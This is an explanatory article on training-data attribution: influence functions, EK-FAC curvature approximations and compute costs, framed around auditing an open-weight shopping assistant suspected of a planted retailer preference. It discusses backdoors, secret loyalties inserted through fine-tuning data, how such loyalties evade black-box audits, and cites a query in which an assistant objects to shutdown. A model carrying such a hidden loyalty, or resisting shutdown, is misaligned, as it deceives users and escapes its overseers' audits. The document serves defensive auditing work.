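# Training-data attribution for auditors who have a model's weights but not its training data

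## What an auditor holds when only the weights are released

Training-data attribution methods trace a machine-learning model's behavior back to the examples it learned from. For a large language model, they rank training documents by how much each contributed to a given piece of the model's output. They need both the model and the documents, but auditors outside the company that trained the model often have only the model. Many developers publish a model's trained parameters, or weights, but not its training text. *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes such weights-only releases as "open-weights" but not "open-data". The missing text matters most when someone may have added material to it to make the model behave in a particular way.

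### How text becomes weights

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on numbers called weights, or parameters. The largest models have about a trillion weights, which take up about two terabytes of disk.

Training sets these numbers. The developer feeds the model a passage and measures how badly it predicted each token using the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. Suppose a passage reads "we buy our groceries at Aldi" and the model, having seen the first five words, gave "Aldi" a probability of 0.1. The loss on that word is about 2.3. If the probability had been 0.5, the loss would be about 0.7. Morris and colleagues describe training as a search for the weights that minimize the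 average loss over the whole dataset.

The search proceeds in small steps, and each step uses a gradient. This is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Training moves every weight a little in the opposite direction:

new weights = old weights − (step size × gradient)

Each training step changes the weights so that the model assigns slightly higher probability to a batch of passages, and to other text that depends on the same weights in the same way. The finished weights are the starting values plus the sum of all these changes, and the file doesn't record which part of the sum came from which document.

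Developers train a model in two broad phases. Pretraining uses trillions of tokens, most of them from the web, and produces a base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then continues training the base model on far less data. It may use example answers for the model to imitate (supervised fine-tuning), pairs of answers with one marked as better (preference optimisation), or a reward for good answers (reinforcement learning). According to Morris and colleagues, a typical fine-tuning set has thousands to millions of samples, often under a gigabyte in total. From here on, "corpus" means all the text from both phases.

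### A shopping assistant with a favourite

Suppose someone downloads an open-weight model set up as a shopping assistant and runs it at home. This takes no special equipment. Meta's Muse Glimmer, covered in The Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (August 2026), can carry out tasks for its user on a Mac or a PC with a single graphics card. When asked where to buy a kettle, a raincoat or a week's groceries, the assistant names the same retailer far more often than its owner thinks the prices justify. The owner gives the weights to an auditor and asks whether someone trained the model to do this. The auditor's query is the prompt and completion whose origin she wants to trace, in this case a question such as "Where should I buy a kettle?" and the answer that names the retailer.

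If someone trained the model to make the recommendation, it is a planted behaviour, meaning one that someone deliberately put into the model without its users' knowledge. Many planted behaviours appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as a code word or a date. In the classic version, a backdoor, the attacker fixes both the trigger and the response in advance.

A secret loyalty is a planted behaviour that serves a particular person or organisation. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, calls that party the principal and includes non-disclosure to operators, auditors or users in the definition. Loyalties range from narrow ones, such as inserting a fixed recommendation when a certain phrase appears, to broad ones. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that with a broad loyalty, the attacker specifies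 only a goal ("advance X's interests") and the model works out what would serve it in each situation. If the shopping assistant has a secret loyalty, it is probably near the narrow end, since it would name one shop whenever a user asks where to buy something.

*Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) describes adding promotional material for an invented company to a model's fine-tuning data so that the model advertises the company in its answers. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained narrow loyalties into open-weight models, and auditors who could only question the models mostly failed to find the loyalties.

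### The same answer from innocent data

The auditor cannot conclude from the favouritism alone that someone planted it, because models that nobody tampered with, as far as anyone knows, also have favourites. Chu and Hou (2026), in *Incumbent Advantage*, gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones, with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. A model indifferent to names would choose the real brand about one time in ten. The models chose it in all 670 valid trials. The advantage was shallow, though, since an invented brand won half of its head-to-head contests once its rating was about 0.075 stars higher. A planted preference might persist even against better offers, or its maker might design it to yield to them to avoid notice. An auditor who repeated this experiment on the shopping assistant would therefore learn something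 about the strength of the preference but little about its origin.

Testing skincare brands against made-up names is artificial, but deployed products also favor well-known brands. Monaco, Lenti and Pierri (2026), in *The Popular Get More Popular*, put recommendation questions from the Italian market to three commercial engines and tracked 1,176 brands. The engines cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. They favored popular brands even with web search switched off, so the preference came from the weights. Monaco and colleagues suggest that pretraining text overrepresents well-known brands because people write more about them, and that models learn this imbalance. Better products may also earn more mentions, and the audit of deployed engines could not separate the two effects. Their controlled experiment came closer, since the same product page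 ranked lower when it carried an invented brand name.

In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) found that models across the industry favour smaller shops over the market leader. In a single assistant, this preference can look deliberate, because popularity explains it less well than it would explain a preference for the market leader. Parikh queried 102 models about 42 kinds of brand. When asked to name a supermarket, they most often said Walmart, but when asked to recommend one and then to pick, they most often settled on Aldi. The pick differed from the name in 26 of the 42 categories, and models from different companies converged on the same pick.

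Parikh then looked for the training stage where the shift happens, using three model families whose developer publishes a copy of the model after every stage. The base models already favoured the recommended brand when a sentence was phrased as advice. Supervised fine-tuning mostly left the pick unchanged, but preference optimisation moved it by 11 to 24 percentage points, depending on the family. Yet in 260,000 preference pairs used for one family, he found only three preferred answers to recommendation requests, and one rejected answer, that named the brand the models later picked. He suspects that the shift comes from the other models that judged which answers were better. For the one family with a single judge, he found a shift of 8 points towards the brands that the judge itself recommends, with an interval of 2 to 14.

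The result has limits. All three families come from one laboratory, the search would miss indirect associations, and in the smallest OLMo model the change in sampled answers came at the reinforcement-learning stage instead. For the shopping assistant, the result still means that a preference for one retailer can arise in fine-tuning without anyone intending it, even when almost no documents mention the retailer. Fine-tuning is also where a saboteur would find it easiest to work. An auditor who had the whole corpus could search it for the retailer's name and find nothing.

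At least three explanations fit what the owner sees: web text that mentions the retailer often, preference training that made the model favor it, or someone planting the behavior deliberately. The training data would differ in each case, so the auditor turns to it.

### What releases contain

How far an auditor gets depends on what the developer published. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into closed, open-weight and open-source tiers, and adds a fully auditable tier. A finer division is useful for attribution, because copies of the model from before fine-tuning, or from several points during training, contain information that the final weights lack.

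| Release | What the auditor holds | Current example | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| API only | Answers to prompts sent to the developer's servers | Claude, ChatGPT | Tests of behaviour from outside |
| Fine-tuned weights | The finished model | Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | Unlimited private tests; gradients for any text she supplies |
| Weights and base model | The finished model and its state before fine-tuning | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (Nvidia) | A check on whether the preference predates fine-tuning |
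| Weights and training checkpoints | Copies saved during training | Olmicro and OLMo 3.1 (Ai2) | A closer date for when the preference appeared |
| Weights and full corpus | The model and the text that trained it | K2 Horizon (IFM) | Scores for the actual training documents |

The categories are less distinct in practice than in the table. Donaghy and colleagues list Qwen, Kimi, DeepSeek and GLM as families whose developers generally publish the final checkpoint's weights, but practice varies within a family. DeepSeek, for example, also published the base model from which it trained its reasoning model R1. News coverage does not always give enough detail to place a model in one row. Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) reports that developers can download and customise Meta's Muse Spark Open, which puts it at least in the second row.

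Few models belong only in the checkpoint row, because developers who publish intermediate checkpoints tend to publish their data as well. Ai2, a non-profit research institute, describes the small models in *Introducing Olmicro* as fully open, and advertises *Olmo 3* as traceable back to its training data. Some much larger models are also fully published. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* reports that the largest of the six K2 Horizon models, which the institute IFM released in September 2026, has 375 billion parameters.

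The auditor of the shopping assistant has three questions, and answering each requires something different. To find out what the model does, she has to run it. An API is enough for simple tests, but the company can change the model behind it. Downloaded weights stay fixed, and she can test them privately as often as she likes.

To find out which training data taught the model to prefer the retailer, the auditor needs the weights and a candidate set, meaning the documents that an attribution method scores. The method compares gradients, which it can compute only for text she gives it, so it can't return a document from outside the candidate set. Without the real training data, she has to score a substitute corpus, such as a public web crawl, and hope that it overlaps with or resembles what the developer used. If she also has the assistant's base model and it shows no preference for the retailer,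 she can look first at fine-tuning, though the base model doesn't give her any text to score.

To find out who put a document in the training data, an auditor needs records of each document's source and date, the supplier of each fine-tuning set, and who had access to the training pipeline. The weights contain none of this, and a published corpus may not either. For example, the developer's web crawler may have collected a page praising the retailer, or an employee may have slipped it into the data. The text is the same in both cases, and so is its effect on the weights if it enters at the same point in training. Tracing the source is harder when one company pretrained the assistant, another fine-tuned it for shopping and a third repackaged it for home use. Publishing a corpus also doesn't establish that it is the complete corpus that produced the weights, a gap that fully documented training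 runs like OPEN-1B aim to close.

### Training data among the open problems

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes 16 unsolved problems in making downloadable models safer. Three concern training data, and all three are about how developers curate it. Developers filter harmful material out of the corpus so that the model never learns it, which matters more for open weights because users can remove any safeguard added afterwards. The paper lists "data provenance/forensics" as out of scope, on the ground that it raises no issue specific to open-weight models.

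An auditor with a model's weights can compute as many gradients as her computing resources allow, but she lacks the training text to compute them on. An auditor examining a closed model from outside lacks the weights as well, so she can't compute gradients at all.

Casper and colleagues do include model provenance, which means working out what a model is and how others have modified it since its release. Some of these methods reconstruct family trees from weights alone. For a repackaged shopping assistant, this could identify the base model and so move the auditor down a row in the table. The methods do not yet handle models merged from several others, or attempts to hide a model's ancestry.

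Casper and colleagues say the general relationship between training data and behaviour is unclear. They cite evidence, including work on influence functions (the attribution method that compares gradients), that models draw general lessons from information spread across many documents, and ask whether unsafe capabilities could emerge from data that a filter had passed as harmless. Parikh's preference pairs are a mild commercial example of this difficulty. Filtering results point in a similar direction. Removing whole technical domains, such as weapons-relevant biology, has left durable gaps in what models know, but filtering for simpler propensities such as toxicity has not given lasting protection. A preference for one retailer seems closer to a propensity than to a body of knowledge. If so, the auditor should not count on finding a small set of documents behind it. Deliberate planting might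 be an exception, since an attacker could well have used a small set.

Developers' own documents help auditors little. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten language-model families, the most downloaded 2025 release from each of ten organisations. Six reports mentioned curating data for safety, in anything from a sentence or two (Qwen3, Gemma 3) to a dedicated section (IBM's Granite 3.3), and none mentioned model provenance. Casper and colleagues note that developers may have taken steps they did not report. They also found filtering results hard to compare because model cards, the summary documents published with a model, often omit how much data the developer removed.

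Proof of training is the method in the survey that comes closest to meeting the auditor's need. It is a cryptographic record that a developer could use to show that a model came from a stated process, such as one that excluded a certain kind of data. The developer has to produce the record, so it doesn't help an auditor if the developer won't cooperate. Casper and colleagues judge that it takes too much computation for training runs with trillions of data points and billions of parameters, and they expect that even a scalable version would be useful for safety only in niche applications.

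## How influence functions and EK-FAC score a training document

If the auditor of the shopping assistant did have the corpus, she might want to know how much one document, say a blog post that recommends the retailer, contributed to the assistant's answer. The direct test would be to train the model twice, once with the post and once without, and compare the probabilities the two models assign to the answer. She would need a new training run for every document she tested.

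Influence functions use the finished weights to estimate how adding or removing a training document would change a model, without retraining it. Hampel developed them in robust statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them into deep learning in 2017. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied them to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, using a compact approximation called EK-FAC. A 2025 tutorial, *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch*, describes EK-FAC as the de facto standard in its family of approximations for this purpose.

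### The counterfactual and the formula

Grosse and colleagues ask how much the log-probability of the completion, given the prompt, would change if the training set held one more copy of the document. The log-probability of a completion is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities, and a rise of 1 makes the completion about 2.7 times as likely. The estimate is:

score(d) = −(∇f)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(d)

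Here d is the document, f is the log-probability of the query's completion, and L(d) is the training loss summed over the document's tokens. The query gradient, ∇f, is the gradient of f rather than of the loss, and ∇L(d) is the gradient of the document's loss.

G is the curvature, a square table with a row and a column for every weight. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the average training loss bends when a single weight moves from its trained value, and the other entries measure how moving one weight changes the slope of the loss with respect to another. The damping λ is a small positive number. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so adding λI to G increases each diagonal entry by λ. The raised −1 stands for the matrix inverse, which for a single number is division. The raised T means multiplying the matching entries of two lists and adding the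 products.

The derivation of the formula assumes the ideal case, in which the average loss over the corpus has a gradient of zero when training ends. Giving document d a little extra weight ε in that average pushes the weights by −ε∇L(d). The weights then move by Δ until the curvature of the original loss, which pulls them back with strength GΔ, balances the push, so Δ = −εG⁻¹∇L(d). The dot product of Δ and the query gradient gives the change in f, which is ε times the score if damping is zero.

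The score has a minus sign because a document's loss gradient points towards weights that predict the document worse. A document gets a positive score when lowering its loss also makes the completion more likely.

One extra copy in a corpus of N documents has a weight of 1/N, so its estimated effect is the score divided by N. Grosse and colleagues interpret their reported values on this per-copy scale, where 1 means one added copy raises the completion's log-probability by 1. Values above 0.1 were rare, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a training sequence above 1. The completions were far too improbable for any one sequence to account for them, so Grosse and colleagues concluded the model had learned them from many examples.

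### A worked example

A model with two weights can show what the curvature does. Suppose G has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, there is no damping, and the query gradient is (2, 1). The table compares the influence score with a plain gradient product, which leaves out the curvature.

| Document | Loss gradient | Plain gradient product | Influence score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, 0) | −(2 × −2) = 4 | −(2 × −2 ÷ 4) = 1 |
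| B | (0, −1.5) | −(1 × −1.5) = 1.5 | −(1 × −1.5 ÷ 1) = 1.5 |

The plain product ranks A first, but the influence score ranks B first. A has the larger gradient, and it acts on the model weight that matters more to the completion, but the rest of the corpus resists changes to that weight four times as strongly. Increasing a document's weight in the training loss by ε moves the first model weight by only 0.5ε for A and the second by 1.5ε for B. Multiplying these shifts by the query gradient gives log-probability increases of ε for A and 1.5ε for B.

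In a real model, any movement of the weights in a steep direction worsens predictions across much of the corpus. According to *Steering by Influence*, a 2026 paper on a related use of these scores, the correction favours influence specific to a concept over directions that disturb the model broadly. For the shopping assistant, that should help a document about the retailer score well against one that merely has a large gradient.

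### How EK-FAC makes the curvature manageable

The smallest model that Grosse and colleagues studied has 810 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have about 656 quadrillion entries. EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) uses a series of approximations to represent this matrix with far fewer numbers.

EK-FAC starts from the Gauss-Newton matrix, which approximates the Hessian. The Hessian is the exact curvature of the loss with respect to the weights. It combines the curvature of the loss as a function of the model's outputs with the curvature of the outputs as a function of the weights. The Gauss-Newton matrix keeps the first and treats the outputs as linear in the weights. Developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss can curve downward in some directions, giving the Hessian negative eigenvalues. The Gauss-Newton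 matrix has no negative eigenvalues, and adding λ to its diagonal makes it invertible.

For language models, this matrix equals an average that the auditor can estimate from samples. She runs a passage through the model and, at each position, draws a next token from the model's predictions. She then computes the gradient of the log-probability of the drawn tokens, which Grosse and colleagues call a pseudo-gradient. She multiplies every pair of its entries and averages each product over many passages. The passage's real tokens serve only as the model's input. Using them as labels would give a different matrix with worse properties.

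The next approximation treats each layer separately. A layer here is one weight matrix that turns M input numbers into P output numbers, so it has M × P weights. EK-FAC sets to zero every entry of G that links weights in different layers, which leaves one block per layer. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) note in *Better Hessians Matter* that the theoretical case for ignoring those links is based largely on networks with a single hidden layer.

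Even one block is too large to store. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million weights, and its block has 16 trillion entries. At each token, the gradient for a weight is its input times the gradient at its output, so each entry of the block is an average of products of two inputs and two output gradients. K-FAC, the method that EK-FAC extends, averages the input products and the output-gradient products separately and multiplies the two averages, as if inputs and output gradients were statistically independent. It therefore only has to store two tables, called Kronecker factors, which are 1,000 by 1,000 and 4,000 by 4,000 and have 17 million entries in total.

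The independence assumption can make K-FAC rank documents in the wrong order. Suppose the first weight in the worked example is alone in its layer, and that its input and output gradient both have size 2 on one token in four and 0 on the rest. The true curvature is the average squared product of the two, which is 4. K-FAC multiplies the average squared input by the average squared output gradient, each of which is 1, and gets 1. With a curvature of 1 for both weights, the influence score equals the plain gradient product, and document A wrongly ranks first.

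EK-FAC corrects part of this error. It computes the eigenvectors of each Kronecker factor, which are the directions that the factor stretches without turning. Pairing every eigenvector of one factor with every eigenvector of the other gives a full set of directions for the layer's weights, 4 million in the layer above. K-FAC estimates the curvature along each direction as the product of the two eigenvalues, the amounts by which the factors stretch their eigenvectors. EK-FAC instead goes through the data again and uses the average squared pseudo-gradient along that direction. For the lone weight, this gives the correct value, 4.

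According to *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), the correction is provably at least as accurate as K-FAC, measured by total squared error. But it changes only the amount of curvature along each direction and, as Hong and colleagues point out, can't recover curvature that couples one direction to another.

Researchers disagree about how much the correction helps. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,797 images of handwritten digits and examined each approximation in turn. Better curvature approximations consistently produced better influence scores, and K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues accounted for most of the loss in score quality. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) saw no clear gain from the correction on language models trained on up to 5.6 billion tokens, and used plain K-FAC. They compressed the gradients first, and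 their main test was whether high-scoring sentences contained the fact or grammatical pattern under study. More accurate curvature need not improve that measure, so both findings could hold.

Language models complicate this because they apply the same weights to every token in a sequence. Grosse and colleagues fit the two Kronecker factors as if the tokens were independent, then estimated the corrected eigenvalues from gradients summed over the whole sequence.

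With the curvature in this form, inversion takes little compute. Once per query, the computer rotates the query gradient into the eigenvector directions, divides each entry by its eigenvalue plus λ, and rotates the result back. Scoring a document then requires only its loss gradient and one dot product with that result, although computing those gradients for a whole corpus takes a great deal of compute.

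Grosse and colleagues set λ in each layer to a tenth of that layer's mean eigenvalue. If the two weights in the worked example shared a layer, λ would be 0.25, and the scores would be about 0.94 for A and 1.2 for B. Heavier damping weakens the curvature correction, and A ranks first again once λ exceeds 0.8.

Because EK-FAC treats layers separately, an influence score is a sum of contributions from each layer. The score also splits approximately across the document's tokens, so an auditor reading a long web page could see which passage contributes most to the score. However, a high score falls on the token just before the one the model is learning to predict. In a passage about George Washington, for example, "President" gets a high score because the model is learning to predict "George".

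### Which parts of the model the scores cover

Grosse and colleagues computed influence only through the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each token separately and hold most of a language model's weights. They treated the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed, along with the embeddings and normalisation layers. They acknowledge that this probably misses some influence.

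Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*, measured the effect of leaving out attention on a small model with about 1.6 million weights in its MLP and attention layers. Their reference was a slow iterative solver for the same formula. EK-FAC scores that included attention had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the reference, against 0.52 for the MLP layers alone and 0.22 for the plain gradient product. Attention held a quarter of the weights and contributed 14.5% of the total influence. Leaving it out reduced accuracy somewhat, but much less than leaving out the curvature, as the plain gradient product does.

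Grosse and colleagues also studied only pretrained models, although many of their queries came from conversations with a fine-tuned assistant larger than any of the four models they analysed. They describe their results as showing which sequences helped put a response into the model's initial repertoire, before fine-tuning, and not why the fine-tuned assistant gave one response rather than another. For the shopping assistant, such an analysis might explain how the model learned about the retailer, but it would miss a preference that someone added in fine-tuning.

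### Which ingredients need the corpus

An auditor who has a model's weights but not its training data can compute the query gradient exactly, because the calculation requires only the prompt, the completion and the model.

The curvature is an average over the kind of text the model trained on, so the auditor can estimate it from a sample of similar text instead of every training document. The model supplies the labels itself, but the sample still determines the inputs to each layer and the model's predictions. If her sample rarely exercised the first weight in the worked example, she might estimate its curvature as 1 instead of 4, and A would again rank above B. The damping usually depends on the curvature too, as in the rule Grosse and colleagues used.

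∇L(d) is the gradient of the loss on document d, so the auditor needs the text of d to compute it. The formula gives a score for any text the auditor supplies, whether or not the developer trained on it.

A newer method, described in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (Kreer, Wu and colleagues, 2026), avoids the curvature matrix. It samples many sets of weights close to the trained ones and measures whether a document's loss rises and falls with the query's loss across these samples. This avoids the errors built into Kronecker factors, which remain however much data is used to fit them. But the auditor still lacks the training text the method needs, because the sampling follows training-loss gradients and the scoring runs the model on every candidate document.

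### Testing the scores against a response function

The formula's derivation assumes that training reached a single best set of weights. Large networks have many equally good sets, and developers rarely train to the end. *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) tested how breaking this assumption affects the estimates. The researchers trained image classifiers on a tenth of a standard set of handwritten digits, deleted one training example at a time, 20 times for each network, and compared the predicted change in test loss with the actual change. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

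| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the finished weights | Response function |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With 20 deletions per network, each figure is rough, but the estimates clearly track the last column and not the other two. That column is the proximal Bregman response function, a local stand-in for retraining. To compute it, Bae and colleagues start from the finished weights and train on an objective that changes the weight on one document's loss and penalises both changes in the model's predictions on the training data and movement away from the finished weights. The penalty on predictions is equivalent to training on the finished model's own predictions as labels. Before the document's weight changes, the finished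 weights are already the best solution to this objective, so it doesn't matter that the original training stopped early. The strength of the penalty on movement is λ, which is also the damping.

Bae and colleagues traced most of the mismatch between influence estimates and retraining to three causes. Retraining from scratch can reach a different solution, damping keeps the weights near their original values, and further training improves a half-trained model for reasons unrelated to the deleted example. In a small language model, unfinished training was the largest cause. The errors from the linear approximation and from solving the equations were much smaller.

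Grosse and colleagues checked influence scores against the response function because retraining large models would have taken too much computation. They measured the correlation between the two for 500 training examples, on small datasets and, using five queries, on the 810-million-parameter language model. EK-FAC did about as well as the much slower iterative method in common use, and better than the plain gradient product. They did not run this check on the 52-billion-parameter model. They also say they do not address how well the response function captures the training effects they ultimately care about.

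This validation is weaker than a retraining test because both the estimate and the standard it is checked against describe small changes around an existing model. Suppose someone planted 200 near-identical reviews praising the retailer. Once the assistant predicts them well, each review has a small loss gradient, and with damping its score will tend to be small too. That is a reasonable estimate of the effect of adding or removing one review. Removing all 200 and retraining might eliminate the preference, but the formula extrapolates linearly from tiny changes. Bae and colleagues found that the extrapolation error rose sharply as they removed more examples. Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex internal circuits.

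The retraining test has drawbacks too. Bae and colleagues argue that the effect of training for longer is a nuisance when the question concerns one document, and that finding mislabelled or influential examples does not require matching retraining exactly. Sindlinger and colleagues note that the result of removing a single example depends heavily on the randomness of training and can miss what documents do as a group. An auditor investigating a planted behaviour usually cares about groups, so she would learn more from retraining without all the documents that the method names.

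*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (2024) proposes a different standard for people who hold only a finished model. They train the model further, once on the full dataset and once with one example left out, and compare the results. This measures the finished model's sensitivity to that example without access to the original training process, but it still requires the training data.

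### From pretraining to fine-tuning

The owner's assistant was trained in at least two stages. To score a document from the last stage, the auditor can use the original formula with the fine-tuned weights, the fine-tuning loss, and curvature estimated on text like the fine-tuning data. Tracing an answer back to a pretraining document is harder, because the document shaped the base model and the answer comes from the fine-tuned model.

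Bao and colleagues connect the two by assuming that fine-tuning keeps the weights close to the base model's. They treat it as if its loss included a penalty of α/2 times the squared distance from the base weights. Suppose a pretraining document shifts one base weight by a small amount, and the fine-tuning loss has curvature c in that direction. The fine-tuned weight then shifts by α/(c + α) times as much. If c is 3 and α is 1, a quarter of the shift survives. If the fine-tuning data have no bearing on that weight, c is 0 and the whole shift carries over. This leads to a score with two inverse curvatures, given here without a constant factor that does not affect the ranking:

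score(d) = −(∇f at the fine-tuned weights)ᵀ (G_ft + λ_ft I)⁻¹ (G_pt + λ_pt I)⁻¹ (∇L(d) at the base weights)

The subscripts ft and pt stand for fine-tuning and pretraining, and λ_ft absorbs α. The pretraining curvature estimates how the document changed the base weights, and the fine-tuning curvature estimates how much of that change remained after fine-tuning. If web text gave the shopping assistant its preference and the fine-tuning data barely mentioned shops, the pretraining documents should keep most of their influence.

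Bao and colleagues checked the closeness assumption on two pairs of models, with 560 million and 2.8 billion parameters. The distance between the fine-tuned and base weights was at most 8% of the size of the base weights. This makes the assumption plausible but doesn't establish that fine-tuning acted like training with the penalty.

They also tested whether the score could find sentences stating a fact that the smaller fine-tuned model was asked about. With light damping, it beat the single-stage formula, keyword search and similarity methods. With heavy damping, it lost most of its advantage over the single-stage formula and the plain gradient product, for the reason the worked example showed. Even the best results were far from perfect retrieval. In a separate case study, they asked the larger model where fortune cookies originated, and it answered China. The highest-scoring article of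 those they examined said that the cookies are not a Chinese tradition and described a similar cookie made in Kyoto in the 19th century.

To compute the two-stage score for a weights-only release, an auditor needs the base model, the fine-tuned model, text resembling the training data from both stages, and the candidate pretraining documents. The fine-tuning text may be the hardest to imitate, because an outsider knows less about it than about a web crawl. Bao and colleagues tested only models fine-tuned to follow instructions, not preference optimisation, the stage where Parikh found the largest shift in recommended brands.

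## What it costs to score a corpus

Scoring documents takes three steps. The auditor fits the curvature once per model. She computes a loss gradient for every candidate document, so this work grows with the candidate set. She also compares those gradients with the gradients of her queries, which requires keeping very long vectors in memory or on disk. A method that reduces the compute or storage needed for one step often does nothing for the other two.

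### Fitting the curvature

Until 2023, the curvature took the most computation. The usual method approximated the inverse curvature iteratively, often needed thousands of steps for an accurate result, and started over for every query. Each step took at least as much computation as a gradient. With EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues fitted the curvature once per model and reused it for every query.

The price is memory. For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, EK-FAC stores one table of eigenvectors for the inputs (M × M), another for the outputs (P × P), and one corrected eigenvalue per weight. Divided by the layer's M × P weights, this comes to:

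(M² + P² + MP) / MP = M/P + P/M + 1

In many language models, one side of each MLP layer is four times as wide as the other. For these layers, the formula gives 4 + 0.25 + 1 = 5.25 extra numbers per weight, so EK-FAC needs another 21 million numbers for the earlier example layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs. If two thirds of the weights in a 52-billion-parameter model are in layers of this shape, EK-FAC needs about 180 billion extra numbers for them, or 730 gigabytes at four bytes each. An H100, a widely rented Nvidia data-centre GPU, has 80 gigabytes of memory. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by splitting each layer's curvature into smaller blocks and ignoring the links between them.

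The formula gives much larger values for long, thin layers. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside each large one. The short side of each thin matrix was 64, and the formula gives 41 for a 64 by 2,560 matrix. The adapter, made up of all the thin matrices, had 130 million weights, or about half a gigabyte at four bytes each. Its eigenvectors took 51.5 gigabytes, too much to fit on the GPU with everything else, so the program kept them in main memory and read them again for every batch of documents.

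Fitting was still the smaller part of the job, taking 46 of 209 minutes with 500 candidate documents and 174 of 1,286 minutes with 2,500 on one A100, the generation of Nvidia GPU before the H100. Yu and colleagues fitted the curvature on every candidate document. An auditor with a larger set could fit it on a sample of fixed size instead, so that fitting time would not grow with the number of candidates.

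### A gradient for every document

Computing a document's gradient means running the document through the model and then working backwards through the layers, as in training. Scanning a whole pretraining corpus therefore costs about as much as pretraining did, which Grosse and colleagues put in the millions of dollars for 2023 models. With the naive method, each new query needs another scan, and Grosse and colleagues tried two ways to avoid this.

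Grosse and colleagues reduced the computation partly by discarding most of the corpus with a keyword search. They used a variant of BM25, a standard ranking formula that gives more weight to query words that are rarer in the corpus. Each sequence's score was the sum of the weights of the query words it contained. They kept the 10,000 highest-scoring sequences for each query and computed gradients only for those.

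They warn that the filter significantly biases the results. If two queries lead to different influential sequences, the model may have learned the two answers from different text, or the search may have matched different words. The filter also hides documents that influence the model through their theme. One of their queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, an unfiltered scan turned up two texts that share few words with that query: a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer does not want its crew to leave, and a story about a man dying of thirst in a desert.

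For the shopping assistant, a keyword filter would find reviews that praise the retailer by name but miss fine-tuning data like Parikh's, which almost never named the preferred brand.

The other remedy was to share one scan among many queries. A document's gradient is the same whatever the query, so one pass over the corpus can serve all the queries whose gradients fit in memory. Only a handful fit without compression. Saving the documents' uncompressed gradients to disk would not help, because reading them back takes longer than recomputing them.

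Grosse and colleagues therefore compressed each query gradient, after multiplying it by the inverse curvature, so that hundreds of queries fit in memory. They replaced each layer's table of M × P numbers with the product of two thin tables that have 32 × (M + P) numbers in total. For the layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, that is 160,000 numbers instead of 4 million. A layer's gradient is a sum with one simple term per token, so the gradient of a short query compresses well. Multiplying by the inverse curvature breaks this structure, but on the 52-billion-parameter model, scores from the compressed gradients were still almost identical to scores from the full ones. When a hundred queries share a scan, the scan's computation per query falls to a hundredth.

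They also estimated how much of the corpus a scan should cover. They fitted a curve to the highest scores from 5 million unfiltered sequences and used it to predict how many random sequences they would have to scan to find ten as influential as the keyword filter's top ten. For most queries, they would need about 5 million. They scanned at least 10 million in their remaining experiments and acknowledged that they had probably still missed some more influential sequences.

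The estimate is reasonable for behaviour that a model learned from text spread throughout its corpus, but not for behaviour learned from a small planted set. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens contains about 29 billion sequences of 512 tokens, so a random scan of 10 million sequences covers one in 2,900. If someone had planted 200 reviews of the retailer in the pretraining data, the scan would have about a 7% chance of including any of them.

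### The arithmetic of a scan

Rough arithmetic shows how the cost grows. Running one token through a model takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass that produces the gradient takes about four more. Ten million sequences of 512 tokens on a 52-billion-parameter model therefore need

10,000,000 × 512 × 52 billion × 6 ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ operations.

An H100 peaks at just under 10¹⁵ half-precision operations a second. At 30% of that peak, the scan takes about 1,500 GPU-hours.

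The table applies the same calculation to other candidate sets. Its last column assumes that renting an H100 costs $3 per hour, and its figures scale in proportion to that price, which varies by provider and contract. The first row assumes four bytes of text per token. The last row covers about 15 trillion tokens, the number used to train Meta's Llama 3 8B.

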